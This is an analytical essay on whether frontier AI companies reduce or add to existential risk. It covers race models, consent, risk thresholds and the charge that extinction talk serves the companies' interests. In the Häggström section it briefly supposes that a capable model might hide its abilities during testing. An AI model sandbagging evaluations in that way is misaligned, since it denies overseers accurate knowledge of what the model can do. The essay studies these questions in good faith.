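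The case for being at the frontier is partly scientific and partly commercial. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Askell and Carlsmith explain that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

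Researchers who need access to the best models don't necessarily need to own a company that makes them, though. Amodei himself wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. If they all did, a safety researcher could do much of this work without adding another competitor. The argument for building at the frontier would then rest mainly on influence, and on the chance that rivals would shut outsiders out.

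### The sum

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful firm never exists. The firm's influence removes two percentage points, and its speeding of the race adds one:

$$10 - 2 + 1 = 9.$$

The firm has made the world safer, even though its own systems may account for a good part of the remaining 9 percent. Now swap the two estimates:

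$$10 - 1 + 2 = 11.$$

The firm could have the same staff, safeguards and sincere intentions in both cases. As with any marginal risk, nobody can check the answer directly.

Amodei accepts that the benefits of this approach are partly offset. He writes that a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His phrase "nearly as fast" also implies that AI would arrive a little later if the company stayed out.

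The more that extra time would reduce risk, the more harm a company does by bringing critical capabilities forward. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach those capabilities, if developers used it for alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Suppose, for illustration, that two more years would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5, or by 2.5 percentage points a year. A company that brought critical capabilities forward by about five months would then add one point of risk, and one that brought them forward by ten months would cancel the two points that its influence removed.

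Amodei could reply that time is more valuable at some stages than at others. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. If so, speeding up the early years did little harm, and only the last stretch needs to be slow. That may be right for laboratory research, but it is less convincing for legislation, because the speedup also makes the last stretch start sooner, when governments are less prepared.

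### The race to the top

The two points of benefit are supposed to come from a "race to the top", in which, Amodei claims, a careful and successful firm leads its rivals to copy its practices. He distinguishes this from a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The firm's influence on its competitors starts with recruitment. Amodei says that when candidates turn down other offers because they admire one of the firm's practices, he asks them to tell those companies why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Copying is also easier when the first firm has published its methods. Publishing detailed analyses of its risks also helps the public oversee the whole industry.

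The recruiting step is plausible, because top AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in a 2016 email that OpenAI had raised every founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after it launched. Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing massive counteroffers. A company that will spend that much to keep its researchers would probably also publish a safety report if that helped keep them.

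A rival might not delay a product to match a more careful company's practices. Safety practices differ widely in cost, and rivals have the most reason to copy the cheap ones. The decisions that matter most for extinction risk, such as holding back a powerful model, are among the most expensive, so rivals are likely to copy those least.

Amodei's account is useful but limited, because he knows why recruits say they came to Anthropic and doesn't sit in his rivals' meetings. Records from those meetings would be better evidence. So would finding that the companies that compete hardest for the same researchers copy the most. The order of events also matters, as does whether rivals copied the demanding parts of a practice or only its name.

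Safety frameworks are the most obvious case in which Anthropic may have influenced its rivals, since they became an industry norm after Anthropic published its first in September 2023. But rivals might have written them anyway, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it, and governments also wanted companies to adopt such policies.

Anthropic's commitment in September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators could have been a cleaner test of whether rivals follow its example. However, Amodei notes that a White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry. If rivals now do the same, it will be hard to tell whether they are copying Anthropic or trying to please the government.

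Rivals can also copy a leader that weakens its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which gave any company that had followed its example a precedent for doing the same. So a race to the top depends on the leader staying careful when that becomes expensive.

### Every competitor can say the same

Altman feared Google, so he helped found OpenAI. Musk later fell out with OpenAI and started xAI to compete with it. Hagy (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that the two men were racing each other to build a safe version of AI because they agreed it could wipe out humanity.

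AI companies can't all be the most careful. One company's claim to be the most careful could be true even if its rivals' claims are false, but outsiders learn little from a claim that every company makes. And if the founders are mistaken, their mistakes add up. Suppose four founders each believe that their company removes two percentage points of existential risk and adds one, when it actually removes one and adds two. Together they raise the total risk from 10 percent to 14 percent, while each believes they have lowered it.

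*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters a lot relative to cutting corners.

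A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Start with the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. The cost is that it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. No team wants to cut further when the gain equals the cost:

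$$\frac{s e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{e n}.$$

With n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up has nothing to gain by undercutting it. Armstrong and colleagues show that it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if the lead is larger than e. If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader sets its safety at 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.2, which would give it a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 percent chance of a success worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing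 by overtaking. The leader wins, but competition from the runner-up still leads it to run a 60 percent risk of disaster.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
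| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger throughout this table. This does not hold when skill matters much more than it does here and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race.

The three researchers were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. Teams without this knowledge all choose the same moderate level of safety, but teams that know they are in a close race choose a much lower one.

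Enmity makes a large difference. With two ignorant teams, halving it removes the danger. This is a problem for the participation argument, because a founder who enters the race out of fear that a rival will succeed has high enmity almost by definition. Musk's emails about DeepMind illustrate this.

In the model, a new entrant's effect on the risk also depends on how much its behaviour differs from its rivals'. In the race between two ignorant teams with enmity 1, the risk is 50 percent, and a third team that behaves like the others raises it to 67 percent. If the third team instead insists on complete safety and the other two don't change their behaviour, it wins only if its capability is more than 0.5 above both of theirs. This happens 1 time in 24, so the risk falls to about 48 percent. It would fall further if the careful team also tended to be more capable than the rest. An entrant that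 starts out careful and then matches its rivals raises the risk substantially.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out the race to the top, since their teams can't make safety easier for one another by publishing methods. Their teams also choose once and never respond to what the others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can stop at any time and watch whether the other has stopped. If each sees this immediately, and the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out slowly enough, neither may ever stop. In a related model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until release. So knowing how close a rival is can push a firm to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has slowed down can let the firm slow down too. Faster detection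 doesn't always help, though. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, it can at first tempt each to wait for the other to stop.

### Is AI coming anyway?

The first premise, that others will build AI anyway, is partly self-fulfilling, because each founder who acts on it adds another developer. Altman decided in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and then helped start a company that gave every later founder another rival to cite.

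The argument is also more plausible for one company than for all of them. If five firms are at the frontier, each can truthfully say that its own departure would change little, even though the departure of all five would change a great deal. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would prefer a joint pause. In January, Amodei objected that an agreement would be very hard to enforce, which is a different problem from inevitability.

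His own view of what is possible has changed. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was urging one. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that the January essay amounted to a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. When the head of a leading company tells governments that nobody can slow AI down, they have less reason to try, so his forecast can affect the outcome.

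Amodei's reasons for the change were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because of authoritarian states and the benefits people would lose. The best support for the premise remains that an American company can't make the Chinese government stop by leaving the field.

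Economists disagree about how hard it is for rivals to stop racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, competitors do not race forever if the risk of disaster is high enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about governments, lists the assumptions behind the case for racing, including the belief that someone else is racing or soon will be.

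### Who makes the estimates

The firm estimates its own effect on the total risk and has a financial interest in the result. If the total comes to 9 percent, its founders can build a valuable company with a clear conscience, but if it comes to 11 percent, they should close it. They can get the estimate wrong without lying, simply by examining the unwelcome figure more critically than the welcome one.

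An exchange from OpenAI's early weeks shows how mixed the motives can be. In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out in the court documents warned Musk that giving AI research away, which OpenAI's founders had been praising in interviews, might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director at the time, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, in part "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup". Sutskever took the objection seriously, but the founders expected open sharing to become dangerous and continued it anyway, partly because it helped them hire.

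Even if potential founders were unbiased, those who started companies would tend to underestimate the risk their firms add, because only the optimists would go ahead. Suppose a new firm would actually add one point to the total risk, and ten people consider founding one. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two points. Each has about a 31 percent chance of concluding that the firm would reduce risk. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 97 percent, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

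The profit motive is a reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else is wrong about how large the two effects are. Critics also have reputations and careers at stake. The sensible response is to ask for outside estimates, and to ask the firm what evidence would change its mind.

Amodei offers one such condition. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has some value because it names a finding that would change a decision. But the condition is very hard to meet, since a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent can still believe that safe AI is possible.

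The promise also doesn't match the participation argument, which it is meant to support. That argument fails if the company adds more risk by speeding up the race than it removes through its influence. This could happen even if safe AI is possible, and the promise doesn't cover it. A better promise would be tied to observable events, such as rivals shortening their safety testing after each of the company's releases, or ignoring its published safety methods for a year.

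OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a careful rival is about to succeed, competing with it mostly adds pressure to rush. OpenAI would have decided which rivals qualified, so the promise left it a lot of discretion.

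Euronews (2026) reports that the company's newer principles no longer include this promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) worries about a small group holding power in the future. This worry leads to a different conclusion, because helping the leader makes things worse if the main danger is that one company ends up with too much power.

### Someone else would do it

Suppose the estimates are right after all, and the firm lowers the total risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9. That would prevent about 82 million expected deaths. Anyone who could prevent those deaths but declines in order to avoid complicity owes an explanation to the people who would have lived.

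"Someone else would do it anyway" is a poor excuse on its own. A hired killer can't defend himself by pointing out that the client would have hired another killer. At most, he has shown that refusing wouldn't have saved the victim. Careful AI companies make a stronger claim, that someone else would do it worse. A doctor who joins a brutal prison service to treat the inmates decently may be doing the right thing, even though her work helps the prison run more smoothly.

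The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this reasoning treated George as a mere channel for producing outcomes and ignored his special responsibility for what he himself does. In one respect, taking the job is easier to defend than founding an AI company, because George would fill an existing post and slow the work down, while a founder creates a new laboratory and has to move fast enough to stay at the frontier.

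Askell and Carlsmith write that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that competition and lack of time shape what Anthropic does. They add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." If Anthropic means this, it can't judge itself only by the one percentage point it takes off the total risk. Suppose its own systems account for 3 of the remaining 9 points. It is then exposing everyone alive to a 3 percent chance of being killed by its products, and its defence is that other companies' products would otherwise have put them in greater danger.

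## Third view: no company may impose such a risk on everyone

Some critics reject that defence because the people facing the 3 percent risk never agreed to it. On this view, a private firm has no right to expose everyone to a serious chance of death, however large the benefits it expects. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Olle Häggström, 2025) introduces the idea with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

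Häggström, a mathematician, compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. A new model can do far more good than saving five minutes. But it could also kill eight billion people rather than four, nobody knows the odds, and unlike the taxi passengers, those people were not asked. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and humanity survived, but this shows little about whether the risk was acceptable, because the taxi would also have landed safely 99 times out of 100.

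### The argument

The view rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a claim against anyone who imposes a serious risk of death on them without their consent or fair compensation.
2. Nobody can compensate the victims of extinction.
3. Almost nobody has consented to the risk from advanced AI.
4. So a company that creates such a risk must stop, or obtain authority from the public.

The second premise is obviously true after the event, but a company could in principle pay people beforehand. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculates that a typical American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would cost $820 trillion, more than six times what the world produces in a year. People in poorer countries would accept less, but no company could afford even a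 hundredth of the total. It could only claim to compensate people with cures and cheap services.

The third premise is hard to deny, but consent is a difficult standard to apply. Häggström himself doubts that informed consent, which doctors need from a patient before an operation, can work for projects that affect millions of people. A single objector could stop any project if everyone had a veto, but without one, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

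This changes the argument from one that requires each person's consent to one that requires a legitimate public decision, because someone who votes against AI development and loses has still not consented. An American election would also leave out most of the people at risk, a problem that also arises on Friedman's view.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hold the strictest position in practice. According to The Decoder, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that every AI company should be shut down. He thinks that some of Anthropic's employees are noticeably better than the rest of the industry but that this makes no difference.

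Their reasoning doesn't depend on consent, though. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the book's website, they approve of society taking justified risks and don't ask for mathematical proof of safety. They think superintelligence is extremely dangerous and would lead to disaster by default. If they are right, building it would also fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The consent argument matters more to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 or 5 percent and expects enormous benefits, because that person might otherwise decide to go ahead.

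### What a board, an investor and an employee would have to do

A board that accepted the argument would stop training more capable models until a public body with the power to refuse had approved the next one. It would also have to turn down capital that it could repay only by building something more dangerous. It could probably keep selling models that pose little risk of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that makes a similar distinction, halting dangerous advances in capability while leaving people with access to today's safe applications.

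Investors who buy newly issued shares or bonds help pay for the next model, so they would have to refuse to buy them. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, though a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. Someone who already owns shares may do more good by voting for the company to stop than by selling to a person who doesn't care about the risk.

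An employee who held this view would at least stop making models more capable. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and left the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that private companies should not decide alone to develop this class of technology. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him calling it a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

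Safety researchers are a harder case, since their work may reduce the risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that leading laboratories put most of their resources into making superintelligence work rather than making it safe. Its writer considers all of this work irresponsible because nobody knows at what point it would lead to catastrophe. The writer has some sympathy for the idea of having people inside who could warn of danger, but doubts how well that would work. A researcher who stays should at least be willing to say publicly that a model isn't safe, because otherwise their presence mainly reassures people.

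### The problem of paralysis

Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and every airline does the same to people who live under its routes. If the first premise covered all such risks, nobody would be allowed to drive, fly or heat a house with coal, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

The word "serious" is meant to allow small risks. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) doubts that a theory of rights can determine which risks are small enough to allow. He cites Robert Nozick, who pointed out that the rights tradition counts even the theft of a penny as a violation, so it has no principled way to ignore small harms. A small chance of a large harm seems no easier to ignore. Requiring everyone's actual consent doesn't help either, because people would block each other's plans until nobody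 could do anything.

Hansson starts with a presumption that nobody may put others at risk, and looks for the conditions that override it. He first considers allowing a risk whenever someone gets a greater benefit from it, but that would let a factory owner poison the neighbours if the profits were large enough. Requiring a benefit for the person at risk would be too strict. A pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey, so this rule would forbid all traffic.

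Hansson's solution is to consider the whole practice. The pedestrian may drive too, and in exchange accepts the risk from other drivers. People can also exchange different risks. One person may live near a factory whose product they never use, but use a product made in a factory near someone else. Both people may be better off as a result. But a society could still place nearly all the danger on its workers and give nearly all the benefits to a protected upper class, leaving the workers only slightly better off than they would be outside it. Hansson therefore holds that others may put a person at risk only within a system of shared risks that is fair and leaves that person better off.

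This differs from standard risk analysis, which adds up everyone's benefits and subtracts everyone's risks. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill an expected 10 neighbours, so under the standard method the manager should send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it is unfair to put so much danger on one man.

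He also argues that averages should guide only some decisions. Minimising expected deaths is a good policy for seat belts, because good and bad luck even out over so many road accidents. They can't even out for a nuclear war or for extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from better luck later.

### Is AI development a fair system?

AI companies could argue that their work belongs to a larger practice of invention, which has made almost everyone richer and healthier than their ancestors. People who benefit from vaccines and electricity accept that new inventions sometimes go wrong. This is the best argument that AI development meets Hansson's condition, and it works well for ordinary software.

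Invention has done more good than harm because people survived its failures and corrected them. A technology that could kill everyone could also end invention itself, so the past success of invention is a poor reason to accept the risk.

The bargain also has to be good for each person. On Jones's figures, a typical American would need benefits worth about $100,000 to justify a 1 percent risk. A young cancer patient might gain that much from AI. A healthy farmer who rarely goes online may not, though cheap new medicines could eventually change that.

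The risk would also be unfair, because everyone would share the danger equally while founders and shareholders would get a disproportionate share of the gains. Drivers impose risks on each other, but hardly anyone can train a frontier model. The public also decides who may drive, how fast, and who pays after a crash. American lawmakers have mostly left the equivalent decisions about AI to the companies, although the European Commission now has some power over models.

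So frontier AI development doesn't currently meet Hansson's condition, at least if the risk is close to what people inside the companies believe it is. Taxes could spread the gains and a public body could set the limits, but neither would be enough while the risk remained too high.

### Risk limits in other industries

Safety standards in other industries give some idea of what level of risk is too high. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby, an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration wants any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which it interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour.

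AI executives and senior researchers have given much larger estimates for their own technology. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in a 2023 interview, and Elon Musk has estimated 10 to 20 percent. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that the more senior employees are, the more they worry.

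Hubinger's figure comes to roughly 1 percent a year, about 20,000 times the nuclear goal. The comparison is a little unfair, because the nuclear goal applies to a single plant and Hubinger's figure covers AI from all developers. But if one company were responsible for only a fiftieth of the danger, its share would still be about 400 times the nuclear goal. The comparison also leaves out severity, since even a bad reactor accident would leave most of the country alive.

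Nuclear engineers base their estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves, while Hubinger gave a personal judgement about something that has never happened. As The Next Web notes, many serious researchers put the chance far lower, some close to zero. This uncertainty is a weak defence for the companies, because regulators wouldn't approve an aircraft for passengers if its manufacturer couldn't estimate how often the wings would fail.

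For this reason, Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, and he thinks they can't yet meet it. They can't test a model in every situation it will encounter. A capable model might hide its abilities during testing, and researchers have to run it before they know whether running it is safe. Tests can't show that the risk is as low as one in a million, but good ones can still find dangers and prevent some releases, so he goes too far in calling the whole approach bankrupt.

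Some people would accept much more than that. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed that everyone choose a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept from AI. His own was 2 percent, partly because he hoped AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98^35, or slightly less than half.

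### How much risk would a cost-benefit calculation allow?

Economists can weigh benefits against risks more systematically than Aaronson did. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept if it wants the greatest total well-being. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1 percent for illustration.

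Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. Call that ratio v, the growth rate g and the annual risk δ. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

$$\delta v < g.$$

At the start, 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than 0.10, so society goes ahead. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and extra money does less for them, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10, because 0.01 × 10 = 0.10.

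How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so people with logarithmic utility should accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction.

Economists say that people are more risk-averse when extra consumption loses value faster as they get richer. They measure this with a coefficient that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much value as the one before. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. At a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is 2 percent. If the annual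 risk were 2 percent instead of 1, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because 0.02 × 6 is more than 0.10.

Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2. He calculates the largest risk worth taking, first with no medical progress from AI and then with a death rate that falls from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200:

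| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk, same lifespan | Largest acceptable risk, doubled lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. At a coefficient of 2 or more, well-being from consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1 percent at a coefficient of 2, or 2.6 percent at 3. But extinction takes away years of life, and those are what longer lives add. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and the death rate works like additional discounting. When deaths halve, the total discount rate falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Future life becomes a third more valuable, and a society could give up a quarter of its chance of survival and break even. This effect accounts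 for most of the last two rows.

The risks that Amodei and Hubinger have stated are well above those acceptable in the model in exchange for money at the higher levels of risk aversion, but mostly below those acceptable in exchange for doubled lifespans. Someone confident that AI will double human lifespans could therefore agree with their estimates and still want to take the gamble.

Consent depends on who gets to choose, which Jones's model does not cover. He notes that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In his model, the same technology justifies a 33 percent risk of extinction for one person and a 4 percent risk for another, but extinction would kill both. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that a few people with unusually low risk aversion will make the decision. Founders of AI companies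 may well fit that description.

### The people whom delay would kill

Jones's point about longer lives is also the best reply to the third view. Around 60 million people die every year. If AI could halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, and the people who would die haven't consented to the delay. A company that stops to respect people's claims would be ignoring the claims of those who would die as a result.

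But Jones's model compares building AI only with never building it, though he acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the technology is safer. Adding a delay to his second model gives a rough estimate of how much the risk must fall to justify waiting. With a coefficient of 2, a doubled lifespan and a 10 percent risk today, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point, and a ten-year delay if it roughly halves the risk. If, as Amodei believes, a year or two of extra alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, a short wait would easily be worthwhile.

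Even if the gamble could save people who are dying, they may not have a right to it. Ambulance drivers may put pedestrians at risk by running red lights to save a patient. This is justified because the public makes the rule, the added risk is small, and any pedestrian might be the next patient. A private driver who imposed a hundred times that risk couldn't justify it by saying he had a patient in the car. If the benefits are as large as Jones's highest figures assume, a company should be able to win the public's permission by explaining them.

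### If other companies carry on

A company that stops may also change nothing, if its rivals take its place. According to the participation argument, stopping may even increase the total risk. Suppose the company's departure would raise that risk from 9 percent to 10 percent. Nearly everyone on Earth would then prefer it to stay, and it is strange for a principle based on people's own claims to require something almost all of them would oppose.

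This is the most serious difficulty for the consent argument, but preferring the smaller of two threats isn't the same as agreeing to it. Someone caught between two reckless drivers may be glad the more careful one is in front, but still has a complaint against both. The public also has only the company's word for the 9 and the 10. A company that believed its own figures could show them to a public body and ask for permission to continue, which the conclusion allows.

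Häggström offers no such exemption. He says companies that continue because someone else would, and because the market rewards it, are like people who always act selfishly when cooperation would leave everyone better off. He doesn't expect moral appeals to stop them, and wants strict American regulation followed by binding international agreements. Cappelen and colleagues explain that such agreements are difficult because a lasting ban needs the whole world to agree, while each country and company would like the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

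Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. This is a step towards public authority but falls well short of what the third view requires, because the companies can continue while they wait for an answer. Yudkowsky would count only an effective international treaty as success, and calls anything else "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". On his estimate of the danger, a company that closed by itself would be doing its duty, but probably wouldn't save anyone.

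## Fourth view: talk of existential risk serves the companies' own interests

The second and third views assume that AI executives' warnings are sincere. Many critics think this is naive and that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

Talk of existential risk could help a company in at least three ways. It could advertise the power of the product, help the company get the laws it wants, or distract people from the harm AI does now. A company could be doing one of these without the others, so each accusation needs its own evidence.

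### Advertising

On this view, warnings of extinction advertise the companies' products, because an AI system capable of killing everyone is presumably also capable of routine work such as a company's accounts. The freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word "criti-hype" for "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". He complains that journalists repeat executives' estimates of the chance of extinction without asking for evidence, which gives the companies publicity that others would pay a fortune for. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

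Anthropic's founders themselves linked AI's power to its danger in an October 2026 letter to prospective shareholders, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay (2026) quotes the letter in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* and considers the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential to be, in some ways, the company's main selling point.

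Warnings can also give a company a reputation for safety, which helps it at its rivals' expense, whereas talk of AI's power helps every AI company. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety".

It is hard to tell how well any of this works. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so years of warnings evidently hadn't frightened investors away. But investors may have bought the shares for the revenue and ignored the warnings. And Meta spent heavily on AI while its chief AI scientist was dismissing the danger.

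### Getting the laws they want

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the method of the tobacco industry, the usual example of a business that misleads the public about danger. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making.

AI executives volunteer warnings of a danger that nobody has demonstrated. Cigarette executives did the opposite when they met in December 1953 to discuss the scientific evidence against their product. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly, and "More research is needed" became their standard defence, which other industries copied. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

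Kayser-Bril thinks the purpose of talking about existential risk was to weaken regulation. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. By Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed some months later to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

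The sequence suggests self-interest, but parts of it have other explanations. An executive can sincerely want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause alone. The final Act also included special duties for the most capable models, so if the companies were trying to escape regulation, they partly failed.

The tobacco comparison also helps the AI companies in one respect. Cigarette makers questioned the evidence because admitting the danger would have reduced their sales and exposed them to lawsuits. An AI company that announces a danger accepts some of the same harm to its business, so the strategy is worthwhile only if it brings a larger benefit.

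Other critics suspect that the companies want strict laws because only a few large firms could afford to comply. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular cynical explanation and rejects it. This explanation predicts the opposite kind of lobbying from Kayser-Bril's theory. California's SB 53 does not fit it well, because the law's heaviest requirements do not apply to smaller developers.

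A more plausible version of the charge is that companies support rules that require what they already do and resist rules that would burden them. SB 53 mostly turned existing practice into law, so Anthropic could support it without changing much. Outsiders could test this by comparing a company's position on each bill with how much the bill would have burdened it.

### Distraction from present harms

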